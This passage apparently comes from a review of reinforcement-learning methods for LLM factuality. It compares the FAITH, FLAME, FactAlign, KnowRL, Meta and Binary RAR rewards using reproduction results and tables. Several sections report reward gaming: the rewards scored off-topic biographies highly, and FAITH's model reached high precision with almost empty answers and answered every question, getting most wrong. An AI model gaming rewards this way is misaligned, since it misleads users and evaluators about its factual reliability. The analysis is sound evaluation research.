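The state term is +2, +1, −1 or −2, depending on the question's state, not on the model's answer. If the state term is −1, a right answer earns 0, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn −1. The state term cancels out whenever PPO compares two answers to the same question, and a value network can learn to predict the term from the state in the prompt.

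On the standard scale, the penalty and the answer threshold are therefore both zero. PPO receives its rewards from a network trained to predict this formula's output, so they may differ somewhat from it. But the model that Amatya and colleagues rebuilt behaved as the formula implies. It almost never refused to answer, even though a separate predictor put between 17% and 56% of the questions in each test set in the "unknown" states.

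Most of FAITH's published gain came before PPO. Dong and colleagues measured precision as the share of known questions that the model answered correctly. For Llama-3-8B, average precision over three question sets was 61.5% after ordinary supervised training and 72.3% after supervised training with the states in the prompt. PPO raised it to 73.8%, and a final step that corrected answers using retrieved passages raised it to 74.3%. The reproduction omitted that final step and used about a tenth of the training questions for PPO. In it, PPO added an average of 0.3 points over four question sets, compared with 1.2 in the original.

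The short answers also came from the supervised stage, which used trivia and science questions with answers of a few words. When Amatya and colleagues asked for biographies, the original Llama model wrote 274 words on average. The average fell to three after supervised training and stayed at three after PPO. FAITH's reward may have helped to keep answers short, because it accepts an answer that contains only part of the correct one.

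Dong and colleagues tested FAITH only on short questions, where brief answers are appropriate. But they present it as a general method for factuality, and a user who asks for a biography would find the trained model useless.

### The same tests for all five

For the shared comparison, Amatya and colleagues trained each method as an adapter on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The short-answer tests were 1,000 questions from SimpleQA and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions. GPT-4o graded the answers. The last column, calculated from the other figures, gives the SimpleQA score per 100 questions after subtracting 1 point for each wrong answer.

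| | TruthfulQA, right (%) | SimpleQA, right (%) | SimpleQA, abstained (%) | SimpleQA score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.6 | 3.4 | 81.2 | −12 |
| FLAME | 42.4 | 3.2 | 85.1 | −9 |
| FactAlign | 43.5 | 3.2 | 81.3 | −12 |
| KnowRL | 40.3 | 3.2 | 82.2 | −11 |
| Meta reward | 23.1 | 5.2 | 41.4 | −48 |
| FAITH | 17.0 | 4.9 | 0.0 | −90 |

The two methods with the highest SimpleQA accuracy scored by far the lowest when wrong answers were penalized. Out of every 100 questions, the model trained with the Meta reward attempted about 40 more than the untrained model, and it got about two of those right and 38 wrong. FAITH's model answered every question and got 95% of them wrong.

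The two models also lost 18 and 25 points on TruthfulQA. These losses came from the supervised warm-ups, not from reinforcement learning. After warm-up, the Meta method's model had already fallen to 23.6% and FAITH's to 16.5%. Reinforcement learning with the Meta reward then corrected 38 wrong answers and made 42 right answers wrong.

For long answers, the team used VeriScore to check biographies and replies to Alpaca-Fact. For the biographies, they also used a language model to remove claims that didn't address the request, then recalculated precision and F1.

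| Biographies | Supported claims | Precision (%) | Precision, relevant claims only (%) | F1, relevant claims only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12.0 | 35.1 | 28.3 | 32.5 |
| FLAME | 10.6 | 33.8 | 29.4 | 32.4 |
| FactAlign | 11.7 | 34.3 | 28.4 | 32.6 |
| KnowRL | 11.3 | 28.1 | 23.7 | 29.1 |
| Meta reward | 10.1 | 34.2 | 30.1 | 34.2 |
| FAITH | 0.4 | 37.4 | 37.2 | 3.6 |

FAITH's model had the highest precision, but its answers had almost no content. Its precision on Alpaca-Fact was only 10.1% because the team scored answers without any claims as zero. Excluding those answers would have raised it to 78.1%.

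The one gain, the Meta reward's F1 of 34.2, was small and no longer statistically significant when the team raised K from 20 to 23. The reward may not have caused it, since the model's F1 before the relevance filter rose from 37.0 untrained to 39.4 after the warm-up, then fell to 38.3 after reinforcement learning.

### What the rewards favoured

Amatya and colleagues also scored the models' answers with each method's reward. If training had worked as intended, each reward should have given its own model's answers higher scores than the untrained model's. Only FactAlign's reward and the Meta reward clearly did, and the Meta reward did so because every other model failed the reward's format check and received the automatic score of −1. FLAME's reward gave the untrained model's answers higher scores than FLAME's own.

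The Meta reward also gave high scores to answers about the wrong subject. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a model trained with this reward wrote that it might have no information about him, then described what garden designers do in general. This answer scored 0.93 out of 1 on the precision term. When asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, the model wrote about the opera singer Kiri Te Kanawa and received 0.67.

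These answers come from a first run that mistakenly left out the relevance term, but that term is worth at most 0.1, so it could not have offset such high scores. A second run with the full reward gave nearly the same test results.

However, such padding was no more common than with the other methods. Supported but irrelevant claims appeared in 36% of this model's biographies and in up to 46% of those from the other methods that answered at length.

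### How much the measurement matters

Setting FAITH aside, no method raised accuracy, precision or F1 by more than two points in the shared tests. Changing how the team scored the same answers made a larger difference:

| Change in scoring | Effect |
|---|---|
| Remove irrelevant claims | Precision falls by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on Alpaca-Fact |
| Check biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search | Precision falls by about 20 points |
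| Raise K from 5 to 29 | The untrained model's F1 on biographies falls from 44.2 to 33.1 |
| Grade TruthfulQA with GPT-OSS-120B instead of GPT-4o | The untrained model's accuracy rises from 41.6% to 46.6% |

The first row is probably an overestimate, because the filter was too strict.

Some of these changes affected the comparison between models because they didn't lower every model's score equally. FactAlign led the untrained model on TruthfulQA by 1.9 points with GPT-4o as the judge, but by only 0.3 with the other judge. FAITH and the Meta reward had large losses with both judges, so those losses are much more reliable than the small gains.

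The choice of evidence reversed some results. FLAME and the Meta reward had slightly lower precision on biographies than the untrained model when the verifier used web search, but higher precision when it used the person's Wikipedia article. The Meta reward's gain with Wikipedia was statistically significant. Wikipedia supports far fewer claims than web search does, so the trained models may have kept to better-documented facts.

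Published gains can't be compared across papers that use different evidence or different values of K. Amatya and colleagues had to regenerate the questions for one test for FactAlign, which shifted the same model's scores by about 19 points.

### How far the negative result reaches

The shared comparison used a single model with 8 billion parameters and trained it once with each method, so it can't show how much the results vary between runs. Training with all five methods took about 140 GPU-hours in total, whereas the Meta team alone had used 40 high-end graphics processors. Training for longer or training the whole model might have given better results.

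SimpleQA was also a poor test for a model of this size. The untrained model got only 34 of the 1,000 questions right, which makes improvements in its factual knowledge hard to measure.

The comparison was unfair to FLAME in one respect. FLAME's main idea is to fine-tune a model on its own answers, so that it doesn't learn to assert facts it doesn't know. To save work, Amatya and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on examples from their earlier reproduction. Llama-2 70B and human writers had produced those examples, so they could include facts that Llama-3.1-8B didn't know.

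Given these limits, the study is good evidence that the methods don't give large gains when another team applies them on a small budget, because a 20-point improvement would have been obvious in tests with hundreds of questions. It is much weaker evidence that the methods don't work at full scale.

It also provides no direct evidence about TruthRL, Binary RAR or RLEC, which were not among the five. He and colleagues retrained a model with TruthRL's fixed penalty, but only as a baseline for their own method, RLEC.

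### A second test of two rewards

In May 2026, Luo and colleagues published a comparison that includes both the Meta reward and Binary RAR. Each raised Llama-3.1-8B's average F1 over five question sets from 61.5 to about 68.

| | Precision: before / Meta reward / Binary RAR (%) | Recall: before / Meta reward / Binary RAR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1 / 55.5 / 54.9 | 75.0 / 73.4 / 73.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2 / 60.3 / 62.7 | 79.4 / 78.0 / 76.2 |
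| Qwen3-14B | 62.7 / 64.9 / 63.8 | 79.9 / 81.1 / 80.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.4 / 54.4 / 54.6 | 63.2 / 73.5 / 74.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9 / 63.0 / 62.6 | 67.7 / 80.6 / 81.0 |

Llama-3.1-8B's recall rose by about 13 points, but its precision hardly improved. The Meta team had reported that the same model's precision rose from 45.0% to 68.1% on six question sets, including these five. On Factory, a set of especially hard questions, precision fell from 58.9% to about 50% with either reward, while recall rose from 59.8% to more than 80%. The trained model wrote more supported claims there, but the number of unsupported claims increased by even more.

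This result is surprising for Binary RAR, which had shortened answers in the original experiments. Both rewards raised recall by almost the same amount, so the cause may be something the two runs shared. Luo and colleagues first fine-tuned the Llama models to write out their reasoning, which the Qwen models already did, and this step may have made the answers more detailed.

Both rewards were baselines for the team's own method, calibration-aware generation. Its main version uses only supervised training. VeriScore checks the claims in each step of a model's reasoning, and a step counts as reliable if the share of supported claims reaches a cut-off. GPT-5 then rewrites the answer to rely only on the reliable steps. The model learns to label its own steps and to write the more cautious answer.

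The cut-off has the same formula as the answer threshold, λ/(1 + λ), where λ is the penalty. Cut-offs between 0.4 and 0.5 worked best, corresponding to penalties of about 0.7 to 1.

With this training, precision rose from 62.9% to 70.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 60.2% to 70.8% for Qwen3-8B. Recall rose by 11 points for Llama and fell by 6 for Qwen. These gains are larger than those from either reward, but the team that designed the method also tested it, and used VeriScore for both the training labels and the final scores.
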